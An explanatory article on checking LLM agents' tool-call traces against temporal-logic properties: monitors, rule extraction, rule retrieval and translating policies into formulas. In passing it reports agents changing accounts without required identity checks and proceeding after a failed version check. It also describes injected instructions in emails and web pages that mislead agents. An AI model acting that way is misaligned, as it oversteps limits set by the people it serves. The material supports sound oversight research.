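# Can software agents choose or write the temporal-logic properties they are verified against?

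## What a formal property of an agent is, and where it can come from

Formal verification checks by calculation whether a system meets requirements that have an exact mathematical meaning. Engineers have used it on railways, aircraft and operating systems. Many of the requirements concern the order of events, and the standard language for those is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced for program verification in 1977. Researchers now apply LTL to software agents, meaning large language models that act by calling tools such as a database query or a payment function.

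Every such check needs a property, which is a formal statement that the agent's behaviour either satisfies or violates. Traditionally, a person writes it. Because agents now act in many settings with many local rules, it has become a practical question whether the agent, or a tool acting for it, could choose or write the property instead.

### From a run to a trace

An agent works in a loop. The language model reads the task and the history so far and proposes a tool call, and the surrounding software executes the call and returns the result to the model. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) record each turn as four items: the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the position in the run. Each record is an event, and the ordered list of events in one run is a trace. The model's reasoning between calls is not recorded as an event. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using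 Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) accept this omission because reasoning has outside effects only through the calls that follow from it.

A customer-service agent for an online shop might have four tools: `lookup` fetches an order, `verify` checks that the customer is entitled to a refund, `refund` pays the money back, and `confirm` sends the customer a confirmation. A typical trace is `lookup`, `verify`, `refund`, `confirm`, where each call has an order number and perhaps an amount.

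Temporal logic formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a single step, such as "this step is a call to refund" (for short, refund). Once someone has fixed a list of propositions, each step is represented by the set of propositions that are true of it, so the logic does not handle order numbers and amounts directly. ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, has a fixed vocabulary of tests for such propositions: whether the agent called a given tool, whether an argument or a result matches a pattern, whether the caller holds a permission, how many calls to a tool have occurred so far, and whether an amount stays under a limit. Ordinary code evaluates each test without a language model.

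If verify is defined as true whenever the agent calls the tool, then a run in which the tool returns "not entitled" and the agent pays anyway counts as verified. A safer definition is "a call to verify that returned an approval". Some rules have no usable proposition. For τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, Xiao and colleagues kept the 37 policy rules that can be checked from tool names, arguments and call order, and left out the rules that depend on facts in the company's database.

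### The logic

LTLf is the version of LTL for runs that end. The steps of a trace are numbered from 1 to n. A formula is true or false at each step, and a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 1. Formulas combine atomic propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and a few temporal operators. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi) defines the operators that refer to later steps. *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser game that teaches the logic, also defines the operators that refer to earlier ones.

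| Formula | Name | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | step i+1 exists and φ is true there |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at step i or at some later step |
| G φ | always | φ is true at step i and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some step j, with j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i up to, but not including, j |
| Y φ | previously | step i−1 exists and φ is true there |
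| O φ | once | φ is true at step i or at some earlier step |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ is true at some step j, with j ≤ i, and φ is true at every step after j, up to and including i |

On a finite trace, X φ is false at the last step and Y φ is false at the first, whatever φ is. De Giacomo and Vardi point out a less obvious difference in G F φ. On an infinite trace, it means that φ is true infinitely often. On a finite trace, it means only that φ is true at the last step, and so does F G φ. Someone who copies a formula from a textbook on non-terminating systems may therefore check a quite different property. The common pattern G(ψ → F φ), "whenever ψ happens, φ happens then or later", keeps its meaning on finite traces.

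The shop's rule is G(refund → O verify), which means that at every step, if the step is a refund, then a verification has already occurred. An "if … then" formula is true wherever its "if" part is false, so the rule constrains only the refund steps. Here is the rule applied to two traces.

| Trace | Step | Event | refund | O verify | refund → O verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | lookup | false | false | true |
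| A | 2 | verify | false | true | true |
| A | 3 | refund | true | true | true |
| A | 4 | confirm | false | true | true |
| B | 1 | lookup | false | false | true |
| B | 2 | refund | true | false | **false** |
| B | 3 | verify | false | true | true |
| B | 4 | confirm | false | true | true |

Trace A satisfies the rule because the last column is true at every step. Trace B violates it at step 2, and the verification at step 3 does not undo the violation. Both traces contain the same four calls, so a test that checks only the final state of the shop's records could pass both. Rules of this form are common. In the running example of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a tool call fails the check because no call to the authentication tool came before it.

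Small changes to the formula change which runs pass, even though a manager might describe every variant as "verify before refunding":

- G(refund → Y verify) requires the verification at the step immediately before. It rejects the harmless run verify, lookup, refund, so for this shop it is probably too strong.
- G(refund → O verify) accepts verify, refund, refund, where one check covers two payments. If the shop wants a fresh check for each payment, the rule is too weak, and G(refund → Y(¬refund S verify)) is the one it needs: a verification has occurred, with no refund between it and the present one.
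- (¬refund) U verify forbids refunds before the first verification and also requires that a verification take place. An agent that looks up a delivery date and stops would violate it.

Xiao and colleagues use an example of this last kind. Their contract requires an approval to occur, forbids refunds before it, and caps refunds at $42, so a proposed $50 refund fails even after approval.

### What a monitor can enforce

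A monitor is a program outside the agent that reads the agent's events and reports or blocks violations. A standard construction turns any LTLf formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one event at a time. Three states are enough for the refund rule: "unverified", "verified" and "violated". The automaton starts in "unverified". A verify event moves it permanently to "verified", and a refund event in "unverified" moves it permanently to "violated". To block violations, the monitor sits between the agent and its tools, checks each proposed call against the automaton, and blocks any call that would lead to "violated".

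This works because the refund rule is a safety property. In a safety property, every violating run has an initial part, or prefix, that no continuation can repair. Trace B is beyond repair after two steps. Compare G(refund → F confirm), which requires a confirmation after each refund. After lookup, verify, refund, the confirmation is missing, but the agent may still send it. This is a liveness property: whatever has happened so far, some continuation satisfies it. (De Giacomo and Vardi find the word not fully appropriate for finite traces, since it often denotes properties that no finite run can settle, whereas here the end of the run does settle the matter. The usage has stuck anyway.)

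Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that can only stop a run can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has access only to the steps taken so far in one run. Suppose a prefix violates the policy as it stands, but some continuation would satisfy it. Because the run might end there, a monitor that guarantees the policy must block that prefix, which also blocks every good continuation. For the confirmation rule, this means that a monitor that can only stop runs must block all refunds to guarantee a confirmation after each one. Schneider also notes that such a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties either. For example, it can observe a deadline passing but cannot prevent it.

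Adding a deadline can partly get around this limit. "Nobody waits forever" is a liveness property, but "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum" is a safety property in Schneider's treatment of availability. For agents, the equivalent is to require the response at the very next step. ContrAgent then prompts the agent to make the required call and rejects any other. The agent can still stop after the refund, though, and blocking calls cannot make it send the confirmation. ContrAgent and AgentLTL therefore both check open-ended "eventually" rules at the end of the run. Schneider's limit does not apply to a monitor that can insert actions, such as sending the confirmation itself, but such a monitor acts in the agent's place.

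A monitor of tool calls also cannot detect harm that involves no tool call. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails and web pages an agent reads. Of the attacks that their rules missed, 82% led to no malicious call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others worked through the text of its reply.

### One run and all runs

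Runtime verification checks actual traces of a system, and each check establishes only what happened in that trace. Older methods cover more. Model checking explores every behaviour of a mathematical model of the system, and theorem proving derives the property from the system's definition. Runtime verification gives up that coverage in exchange for what *Introduction to Runtime Verification* describes as very precise information about a single execution. For language-model agents there is almost no alternative, because nobody has a tractable model of everything a large language model might do next.

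A small experiment in *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) illustrates the difference. A demonstration system of three cooperating agents had a rule that a hand-over to the greeting agent must lead to a greeting and then directly back to the main agent. Ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three roles produced no violations, while ten runs with a much smaller Llama model in two of the roles produced occasional ones. The ten clean runs are evidence that the first setup follows the rule, but they don't prove that another run would.

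A monitor that can block tool calls can guarantee a safety property for all runs. If every tool call has to pass the monitor, no run can contain an unverified refund, whatever the model proposes. The guarantee holds only as far as the recorded events are accurate and complete. If staff verify a customer by telephone and no event records it, the monitor will block a legitimate refund. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that enforcing rules that depend on history requires reliable records of where data came from and benchmarks that log them. Some requirements cannot be checked one trace at a time. As Schneider explains, whether a secret leaks into an output depends partly on what the output would have been in other possible runs.

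### Choosing a property and constructing one

A guarantee is only as good as the property that was verified. One way to get a property is to choose it from the shop's existing library of formulas. Something then has to select the formulas that apply to each conversation, such as the refund rules for a complaint or perhaps the privacy rules for an address change. The other way is to construct a formula that nobody has written before. The two methods overlap, since filling the pattern G(a → O b) with refund and verify gives a new formula with an existing structure. A bad choice omits a relevant rule or applies an irrelevant one, while a bad construction can also produce a rule that is wrong in every conversation.

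The source material for either varies. It may be text, such as the shop's refund policy, or recorded runs of agents or staff, from which a program infers which events regularly precede others. It may be a supervisor's verdicts on which runs are acceptable, in which case a program searches for a formula that separates the acceptable runs from the rest. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys that line of work. The source may also be just the prompt for the task at hand, such as "refund this customer if the parcel never arrived".

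People look for such sources because writing properties by hand is slow. Rozier (2016), in *Specification*, called it "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems. In one study of automated air traffic control that Rozier cites, the inputs took over 100 person-hours to prepare, and the model checking took under 10 hours of computer time. A follow-up needed over 1,000 person-hours of preparation for 1,620 checks averaging about five minutes, or roughly 135 hours of computing. These figures overstate the time spent on the properties themselves, since the inputs also included a formal model of the system. Monitoring an agent at runtime requires no such model, so writing the properties is most of the formal work in that case. Properties also have to be written from requirements documents, which Rozier describes as mixing how a system is built, how it should behave and why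 it complies with the rules, sometimes in one sentence.

Language models can produce formal text quickly, but much of the work then shifts to checking it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of model translations from English into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept the meaning of the original. PDDL is not LTL, and the survey rates most of its main claims at the lowest grade of certainty, so the figure serves more as a warning than as an estimate of how accurately models translate temporal rules.

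*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that sells formal verification, argues that most systems lack a formal specification because nobody has decided what they should do in every case, and that easy machine-made proofs would not change this: "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." Galois spent several years formalising the PDF file format and ended with a specification that neither matched existing PDF readers nor captured what they ought to do. The argument applies most strongly to complete specifications. A rule like G(refund → O verify) covers one part of an agent's behaviour, and the shop may well have a firm view about that part. But it may have no view on whether last week's verification still counts, or whether a replacement parcel is a kind of refund. Writing the formula settles such points, so a tool that writes it makes policy for the shop.

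## Choosing which rules to check in a given situation

Choosing rules is easier than writing them, because a person has already decided what each rule should require. A tool still has to pick the right rules for the situation and match their terms to the agent's tool calls. The difficulty depends on whether the tool chooses from general patterns with blanks to fill in, sentences in an agent's instructions, or finished formulas filed under the actions they govern.

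### A catalogue of patterns

The standard catalogue of patterns, *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999), offers templates for eight common kinds of requirement, so that engineers don't have to write temporal formulas from scratch. The table gives six, with examples for the online shop and the number of times each appeared in a survey of existing properties. The other two, precedence chain and response chain, extend precedence and response to sequences of events.

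| Pattern | Example for the shop | Formula | Found in survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | no call ever deletes an order | G ¬delete | 85 |
| Universality | every call has an order number | G numbered | 119 |
| Existence | the agent looks up an order at least once | F lookup | 26 |
| Bounded existence | the agent pays at most two refunds | (longer) | 1 |
| Precedence | a refund needs an earlier verification | G(refund → O verify) | 26 |
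| Response | a confirmation follows every refund | G(refund → F confirm) | 245 |

Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 properties from at least 35 sources, and 511 of them (92%) fitted one of a small set of patterns. About ten were clearly wrong as written, so a stock of existing formulas can contain mistakes. The survey covered hardware, communication protocols, operating systems and similar software, and more than half of the properties came from the researchers themselves, their collaborators and their students. It therefore does not show that agents' policies have the same mix of patterns. Precedence made up only 5% of the sample, but it is the pattern that a monitor can best enforce by blocking tool calls.

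A pattern also has a scope, which is the part of the run where it applies. The scope can be the whole run (global), the part before or after some event, or the stretch between two events. A fifth scope, "after Q until R", is like "between Q and R" except that it also covers a stretch in which R never comes. Suppose the shop's rule is "verification precedes refund". Four of the scopes give these verdicts on three short runs:

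| Run | Global | After lookup | Between lookup and confirm | After lookup until confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verify, lookup, refund, confirm | satisfied | violated | violated | violated |
| refund, confirm | violated | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| lookup, verify, refund, confirm, lookup, refund | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

The second run is plainly bad, but three of the four versions accept it. The run contains no lookup, so their scope never opens and they hold vacuously, meaning only because the situation they cover never arose. In the third run, the agent handles two orders and verifies only the first. Only the last version catches this. The "between" version misses it because the agent never sends the second confirmation that would complete the stretch. Whoever picks the scope has to anticipate such runs.

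More choices remain after the scope. Smith, Avrunin and colleagues (2001), in *PROPEL*, tried to write real requirements with the patterns and found that these missed subtle differences in meaning. They turned each pattern into a template with explicit options. For the response pattern there are six. Applied to "a confirmation follows a refund", they are:

- whether several refunds may share one confirmation;
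- whether the agent may send more than one confirmation;
- whether other calls may come in between;
- whether a confirmation may occur before any refund;
- whether a refund has to happen at all;
- whether the requirement applies again to later refunds.

Together these give 64 versions of one pattern. The precedence template leaves similar choices open, and the variants of the refund rule in the previous section differed in how they settled them. Even with every choice settled, the template doesn't require the verification and the refund to concern the same order, because its blanks hold only event names. An agent could satisfy it by verifying order 17 and refunding order 18.

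### Taking rules from the agent's own instructions

Most deployed agents already have a list of rules in their system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer writes. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, present AgentPex, a tool that extracts these rules and checks recorded runs against them. It reads the system prompt, the tool schemas (machine-readable descriptions of each tool's name and parameters), the user's task and the log of the run. Separate calls to a language model then produce several kinds of specification:

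- The output specification covers what the agent tells the user, for example "do not give subjective recommendations or comments".
- The transition specification covers order, co-occurrence and mutual exclusion among at least two actions, such as checking a customer's identity before changing an account.
- Forbidden edges are pairs of tools where the second must never directly follow the first. In LTLf such a pair is G(a → ¬X b).
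- The argument specification sets the permitted types and limits of tool arguments. Most of it comes straight from the schemas.
- The predicted plan and predicted final state describe how this particular request should go.

For the policy rules, the prompts require the model to extract only what the text states, add no "best practices", and return an empty list if it finds no explicit rule. Otherwise, a model could easily produce plausible rules that nobody had adopted, and the agent would fail for breaking them. Such rules would do even more harm when a tool blocks actions. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a system that withholds data-changing tools until their prerequisites hold. It includes a similar instruction to apply only the prerequisites that the policy states for the tool, so that no action waits on an inferred condition.

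AgentPex departs from this principle in its predicted plans, which a model generates from the request. In the paper's airline example, a customer with seven reservations asked the agent to find clashes and cancel the duplicates, and the agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cancelled the right two. τ²-bench gave the run full marks because the final database was correct. AgentPex had extracted 68 output rules and 36 transition rules for the airline, and it found four overly warm or subjective remarks and four messages that combined text with a tool call, which the airline's prompt forbids. It also marked the agent down for not fetching the reservations again after the cancellations. The predicted plan included that step, which is sensible practice, but according to the paper no airline rule required it.

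A language model, rather than a logic engine, does most of the checking. The model, GPT-5 mini in the experiments, reads each list of rules and the run, then gives a score from 0 to 100 according to a written rubric. For forbidden edges, ordinary code instead compares each consecutive pair of calls with the list. This check is exact, but it doesn't catch badly chosen rules. One of the paper's sample edges bans cancelling a reservation directly after sending a certificate, with the reason "refund must follow verification", which hardly supports a ban on that pair.

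Sharma and colleagues used the tool to check 424 τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in airline, retail and telecom service. Of the 58 Claude runs that the benchmark scored as perfect, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. This rate is less alarming given that one rule, which bans combining text with a tool call, accounted for 449 of the 723 violations counted. Other findings were more serious, including seven cases in which o4-mini changed accounts without the required identity check.

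The extraction was mostly accurate in small manual checks on the telecom runs. The prompt fully supported nine of ten sampled rules, and the tenth had lost a condition. Nine of ten sampled passages of the prompt appeared in the extracted rules. None of 13 flagged output violations was a false alarm. These samples are too small to establish a low error rate, and the researchers did not measure how much the scores vary when the same judge scores the same run again. The tool was a weak substitute for the benchmark's own answer key, since at one threshold its output score flagged 48% of the runs that had failed their task.

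### Tying a general rule to one run

A rule such as "validate an artifact before using it" doesn't specify a tool or file. To apply it, a monitor must identify which object in the run is the artifact, which step uses it, and which step would count as validating it. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built to do this for agents that use skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, scripts and tools. Skills usually include rules for their use, written in English.

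Their main example is an agent that processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. One skill estimates the camera's own motion and outputs a transform, M. Another uses M to align the frames and produces a mask of moving objects, and a last step checks the format of the mask. The agent never validates M. Every single call looks normal and the final check passes, but the mask rests on an estimate that nothing has verified. VIGIL handles the case in three steps:

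1. Ordinary code turns the tool calls into events with named arguments, a status and an output. The record now shows that event 3 produced M and that event 5, the alignment, took M as its `transform` argument.
2. A language model drafts the rule in a small policy language, using only action and argument names that occur in the record. Here the draft is a precedence rule with a variable x: an alignment whose `transform` is x needs an earlier validation whose `target` is the same x.
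3. Code turns the draft into one condition per event and passes the conditions to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all be true together. The condition for event 5 requires an earlier validation of M. The record contains none, so the record and the condition contradict each other. The solver identifies event 5 as the source of the conflict, and the monitor can block that call.

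With the variable, the shop's rule would become "a refund for order x needs an earlier verification of order x", so verifying order 17 would not cover a refund on order 18, as it would under the plain pattern. The policy language is otherwise close to the 1999 catalogue. It has absence, precedence, response, response within a fixed number of events, and two further forms, one of which covers requirements on the final version of a deliverable.

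Skill authors write their skills' rules in English, and the system's operator can add rules that span several skills. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, translates the English into formal statements. Code rejects statements that are malformed or refer to things absent from the run, and the solver alone decides whether the run complies. The code can't detect a well-formed statement whose meaning differs from the English rule. In one case the English rule limited *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the formal statement omitted "bulk", so the monitor flagged a violation when the agent moved a single appointment. The next section covers how often such translation errors occur.

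The main test used 152 labelled runs from two benchmarks of agent skills, 72 with a violation and 80 without. Li and colleagues compared the monitor with AgentSpec and Progent, which check one proposed call at a time, and with a language model that read the whole run.

| System | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
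| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The judge in the third-to-last row of figures was the same model that drafts VIGIL's rules, so the gain of 21 detections came from the record and the solver rather than a better model.

VIGIL's advantage depends on the kind of violation. On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, it led the next best system by less than half a point on F1, a combined measure of detections and false alarms. Linking rules to particular arguments mattered most. Without it, the share of violations found fell from 95.8% to 63.9%. The researchers left out runs whose rules were ambiguous or whose records lacked the needed evidence, so these results apply to clear cases.

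They then monitored 216 runs of skills that companies such as NVIDIA, Databricks and Cloudflare distribute, replacing external command-line tools with harmless stand-ins. The monitor raised 44 alerts, of which 34 proved to be real violations. These counts don't show how many violations it missed. In one confirmed case, a core Databricks skill required agents to stop if the command-line tool was older than a certain version. The skills covering deployment did not repeat the rule, and an agent went ahead after its version check had failed.

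### Retrieving only the relevant rules

AgentPex checks each airline run against all of its extracted rules. With hundreds or thousands of rules, this becomes slow, and a language model may miss some of them. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract temporal-logic rules from policy documents, then refines them and groups them by action. People may correct the result. When the agent proposes an action, the system fetches only the group for that action, so it does not check a purchase against the rules on deleting data.

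On the researchers' own benchmark of web agents under attack, the system identified 90.1% of the violated rules, using about 10 language-model queries per run. A baseline that asked a model about every rule in turn identified about 72%, used about 29 queries and raised more than three times as many false alarms. Evidently, a system can fetch fewer rules without missing more violations. But the 90.1% covers the whole process, including fact-finding and checking, so it isn't a measure of retrieval accuracy. Filing rules by action can also cause misses, because a rule filed under the wrong action won't be retrieved when it applies.

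Results vary widely in studies that measure retrieval by itself. *Agentic-ZTA* (2026) describes an access-control system with seven rules, in which a search by similarity of meaning placed the right rule in the top three for all seven test queries. Each query described the condition of one rule, so the task was about as easy as it could be. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026), which uses 1,000 rules, reports that standard search methods lose accuracy because the description of a situation and the rule for it are often worded differently, and that errors accumulate when a case needs several retrieval steps.

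Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) report the test closest to the refund agent in *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*. They took 85 moments just before an airline agent acted and searched 122 statements for the one that governed each decision. The right statement came first 7% of the time. Four search methods placed it in the top five in 18% to 24% of cases, and in 55% to 60% of cases in a retail setting with 51 statements. When the correct decision was to verify something first, which is the situation the refund rule exists for, the right statement appeared in the top five 5% of the time. The statements came from the benchmark's task descriptions, not a real policy manual, which might be easier or harder to search.

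The wrong statements still helped. A small language model that classified each action as allowed, needing verification or forbidden scored 0.58 with the top search result, 0.60 with the correct rule and 0.32 with a random statement, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sample came from only 15 tasks, and the margin of error is wide enough that the true difference between using the top result and using the correct rule could be large. Even if the effect is real, it would not carry over to a formal monitor. A language model can use a related rule to help classify an action, but a monitor given the formula for baggage fees will check only baggage fees.

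Agents that look up rules for themselves do only moderately well. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent models on 240 cases in fields such as tax, procurement and cybersecurity, with the rules in their original documents and the facts spread over many files. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 62.5% at identifying the applicable rules and how they depend on one another. It reached the right answers 55.3% of the time when it had to find the rules and 60.4% when it was given them, so most of the difficulty lay in establishing the facts, which a monitor must also do, and in applying the rules to them.

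Some agents barely consult the rules. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare administration, measured the share of relevant handbook policies that each agent opened. The average was 18.5% in runs that failed on policy compliance and 66.4% in runs that failed because the agent made something up, so reading the policy did not guarantee following it. These are correlations among failed runs, but they favour having a separate program fetch the rules over leaving the choice to the agent.

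### What a fixed list leaves out

Even perfect retrieval would return only rules that somebody had written. Suppose the shop caps each refund at $42 but has no rule on total refunds. An agent that pays $80 as two refunds of $40 complies with every rule in the library. AgentPex has the same limitation because it bans inferred rules, so it finds no policy violation in behavior that the prompt doesn't cover.

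In the study of deployed skills, a bundle from the security company Trail of Bits combined a memory-error detector with two fuzzers, programs that feed software random inputs to make it crash. The detector maps more than 16 terabytes of address space without reserving memory, so the fuzzers' memory limits have to be switched off or the tests may miss crashes. The bundle's documents mentioned the setting for each fuzzer but never stated that an agent using the skills together must switch the limits off. An agent turned on the detector and left the limits in place. Li and colleagues caught this with an additional rule that they derived from the detector's documentation, which was outside the bundle. Selecting from the bundle's explicit rules would not have produced that rule.

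A catalogue of patterns is less restrictive, since someone can fill in the blanks with a new hazard, but it still limits the form a property can take. In the 1999 survey, 44 properties fitted no pattern, although every property that the researchers' group wrote after creating the catalogue did fit. The catalogue may have been sufficient, or people who have a catalogue may choose properties that fit it.

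A list of rules also doesn't show which ones matter most. This becomes a problem when rules conflict, or when a tool reports hundreds of violations and someone must decide which to read. AgentPex assigns importance to whole categories. Its overall score is a weighted average, but it can't exceed the lowest score in a critical category. The output specification is critical, and the transition specification, where identity checks belong, is one level lower. In the airline example, four stylistic remarks therefore held the total at 85. Under the same formula, a run whose only deduction is for one severe transition violation would score above 90. The model averages have a similar flaw, since o4-mini had the best transition score of the three models even though it was the only one that skipped identity checks.

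ShieldAgent gives each rule a weight, which it learns from runs labelled safe or unsafe. It then compares taking an action with not taking it. The probability of each option is proportional to exp(s), where s is the sum of the weights of the rules that the option satisfies, and the action goes ahead if its probability exceeds the alternative's by a set margin. Suppose "verify before refunding" has weight 3, "refund lost parcels at once" has weight 1, and the customer is unverified. Refunding satisfies only the second rule and not refunding satisfies only the first, so the probabilities are about 0.12 and 0.88, and with a margin of zero the system blocks the refund. It would allow the refund if the weights were swapped. Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate and treating them all as absolute would cause many false alarms, but this means that one rule can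 override another that the shop considers absolute.

The ranking comes from the tool's designers in AgentPex and from the labelled examples in ShieldAgent, rather than from the policy. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers write more structured prompts that separate mandatory constraints from optional guidance. The shop itself would then decide that an identity check outranks a polite tone, and a tool could read that decision along with the rules.

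## Translating a written rule into a formula

The rules in a prompt or a skill are written in English, and a logic-based monitor can check them only after they are translated into formulas. Language models now do this quickly and nearly always produce well-formed formulas, but the formulas often mean something different from the original sentences.

### From a sentence to a grounded formula

*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: lifting, translation and grounding. Suppose the shop's policy includes the rule "confirm before each refund", meaning the customer must agree to a refund before the agent pays it, and the shop has added a tool called `ask`, which asks the customer a question and returns the answer.

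| Step | What the translator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting | replaces the phrases about the shop with placeholders | "p1 before each p2" |
| Translation | turns the words about time and logic into operators | G(p2 → O p1) |
| Grounding | ties each placeholder to recorded events | p1 is a call to `ask` that returned "yes"; p2 is a call to `refund` |

Lifting makes the problem smaller, because "back up before each update" has the same form as the refund rule. A translator can therefore learn temporal structure from sentences about any subject. But nobody can evaluate the lifted formula on a trace until the placeholders are defined.

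A formula with the correct structure still expresses the wrong property if one of its propositions is badly defined. The shop has a tool called `confirm`, which sends the customer a message after the payment. A program that matches words to tools by similarity would probably tie p1 to that tool. The monitor would then block the refund in the run `lookup, ask, refund, confirm`, because no message had gone out yet. It would also allow an agent to send the message first and then pay the refund without asking anyone. In the formulas below, confirm stands for the customer's agreement, not for this tool.

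### Two readings of one sentence

Even with the right definitions, "confirm before each refund" doesn't settle whether one confirmation can cover several refunds. The two readings have the same forms as two of the earlier verification rules:

- **Shared:** G(refund → O confirm). One "yes" from the customer covers every later refund in the run.
- **Fresh:** G(refund → Y(¬refund S confirm)). The agent must have paid no other refund since the last "yes", so each refund uses up the agreement.

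The Y in the fresh formula is easy to leave out, but without it every refund would violate the formula. "No refund since the confirmation" covers the present step too, so it is false whenever the present step is a refund. Y moves the test back by one step.

The shop might want either reading. If a customer with three lost parcels agrees to all three refunds in one answer, the fresh formula blocks the second payment. Under the shared formula, an agent can get the customer's agreement to a $10 refund and then pay a different refund of $40. A rule with a variable for the order number, like those in VIGIL, would handle both cases, but order numbers don't appear in the English sentence.

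To check whether two formulas are equivalent, researchers use a solver to search for a run that satisfies one and violates the other. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent. Every run that satisfies the fresh formula also satisfies the shared one, but the run "confirm, refund, refund" satisfies only the shared one, so the two are not equivalent. If a benchmark's reference answer is the fresh formula, a translator that answers with the shared one gets no credit, although the shared formula is a reasonable reading of the rule.

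Ambiguity of this kind is common. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, point out that "every request is followed by a grant" could mean a grant in the same step, in the next step or at any later step. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, use a related logic that describes what groups of agents can bring about. One of their test sentences, "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area," could mean that each rover can guarantee this alone or that the rovers can guarantee it only together. The reference answer contains a formula for each reading, and a translator has to produce both to score. If a translator returned both readings of the refund rule, the shop would choose between them.

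### How much accuracy grounding costs

English and colleagues measured structure and grounding separately. Logical equivalence compares the formulas with their placeholders unfilled. Grounded equivalence also requires every placeholder to refer to the right thing. The test set, VLTL-Bench, covers three simulated systems, each with four to seven actions or conditions and 44 to 175 objects or places. The researchers compared their system, GinSign, with Lang2LTL, an earlier system that matches phrases to names by similarity of meaning.

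| System tested | Lang2LTL, structure | Lang2LTL, grounded | GinSign, structure | GinSign, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Search and rescue | 100% | 59.0% | 100% | 93.4% |
| Warehouse | 100% | 38.8% | 100% | 95.0% |

The warehouse instructions are the hardest to translate because they rarely use the system's names. A sentence may mention a "bookbag" and "shipping" where the system has `backpack` and `loading_dock`.

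One wrong placeholder makes the whole formula wrong, so small grounding errors compound. For individual phrases, Lang2LTL scored 86.2%, 77.6% and 61.8% in the three systems. The squares of these numbers are 74%, 60% and 38%, almost exactly its scores for whole formulas, as one would expect if a typical formula had two placeholders and the errors were independent. At the warehouse rate of 61.8%, a rule with four placeholders would be translated correctly only about 15% of the time.

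GinSign avoids most of these errors by choosing in stages. A small classifier reads the phrase and picks one of the system's actions from a list. It then picks each argument from a list of objects of the right type. For the shop, it would first pick `refund` from the tools and then consider only order numbers for the order argument. An agent's tool schemas already contain most of the information needed for these lists. But the classifier can pick only from the list, so someone would first have to define "`ask` returned yes" as an entry.

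The high scores also depend on familiar vocabulary. When the researchers withheld one of the three systems from training and tested on it, the F1 score for choosing arguments fell from above 90% to between 61% and 73%. A team that connects such a translator to its own tools would also be using it on vocabulary it wasn't trained on.

### Well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, found a wide gap between the form and meaning of formulas. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on requirements from thirteen fields, including medical devices, finance and web services, with definitions of each requirement's propositions. The model first writes a stylised English sentence, such as "always, if p, then eventually q", and ordinary code converts it into LTL without error. A logic tool then rejects any formula that no run could satisfy or that every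 run would satisfy, and a repair program tries to fix the rejected formulas.

On the held-out tenth of about 219,000 requirements, 93.7% of the outputs were syntactically correct, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula. The logic tool and the parser caught only 28.4% of the errors. The other 71.6% went undetected because they were formulas that some runs satisfy and others violate. Both readings of the confirmation rule would pass these checks. So would the fresh formula without its Y, because a run with no refunds satisfies it.

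Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the undetected errors by hand. In 41, the model had grouped the parts of the formula wrongly, for example writing (p U q) → r where the reference had p U (q → r). In another 28, it had confused similar operators, most often "until" (U) and "weak until" (W). The formula φ W ψ is like φ U ψ except that ψ may never happen, and if it never does, φ must hold throughout. The shared reading of the shop's rule can be written (¬refund) W confirm. With U instead of W, the formula would require a confirmation in every run, just as (¬refund) U verify requires a verification.

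General-purpose models did worse on this test. With five examples in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced an equivalent formula 15.4% of the time, GPT-4o 14.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12.9%. These models are all from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how current ones would do.

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues cite a range of 24.8% to 34.2% for translation into the planning language PDDL. This range has the same weakness. It comes from *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark on which GPT-4o wrote valid, plausible-looking descriptions 94.4% of the time and correct ones 24.8% of the time. The best model specially trained for the task scored 34.2%.

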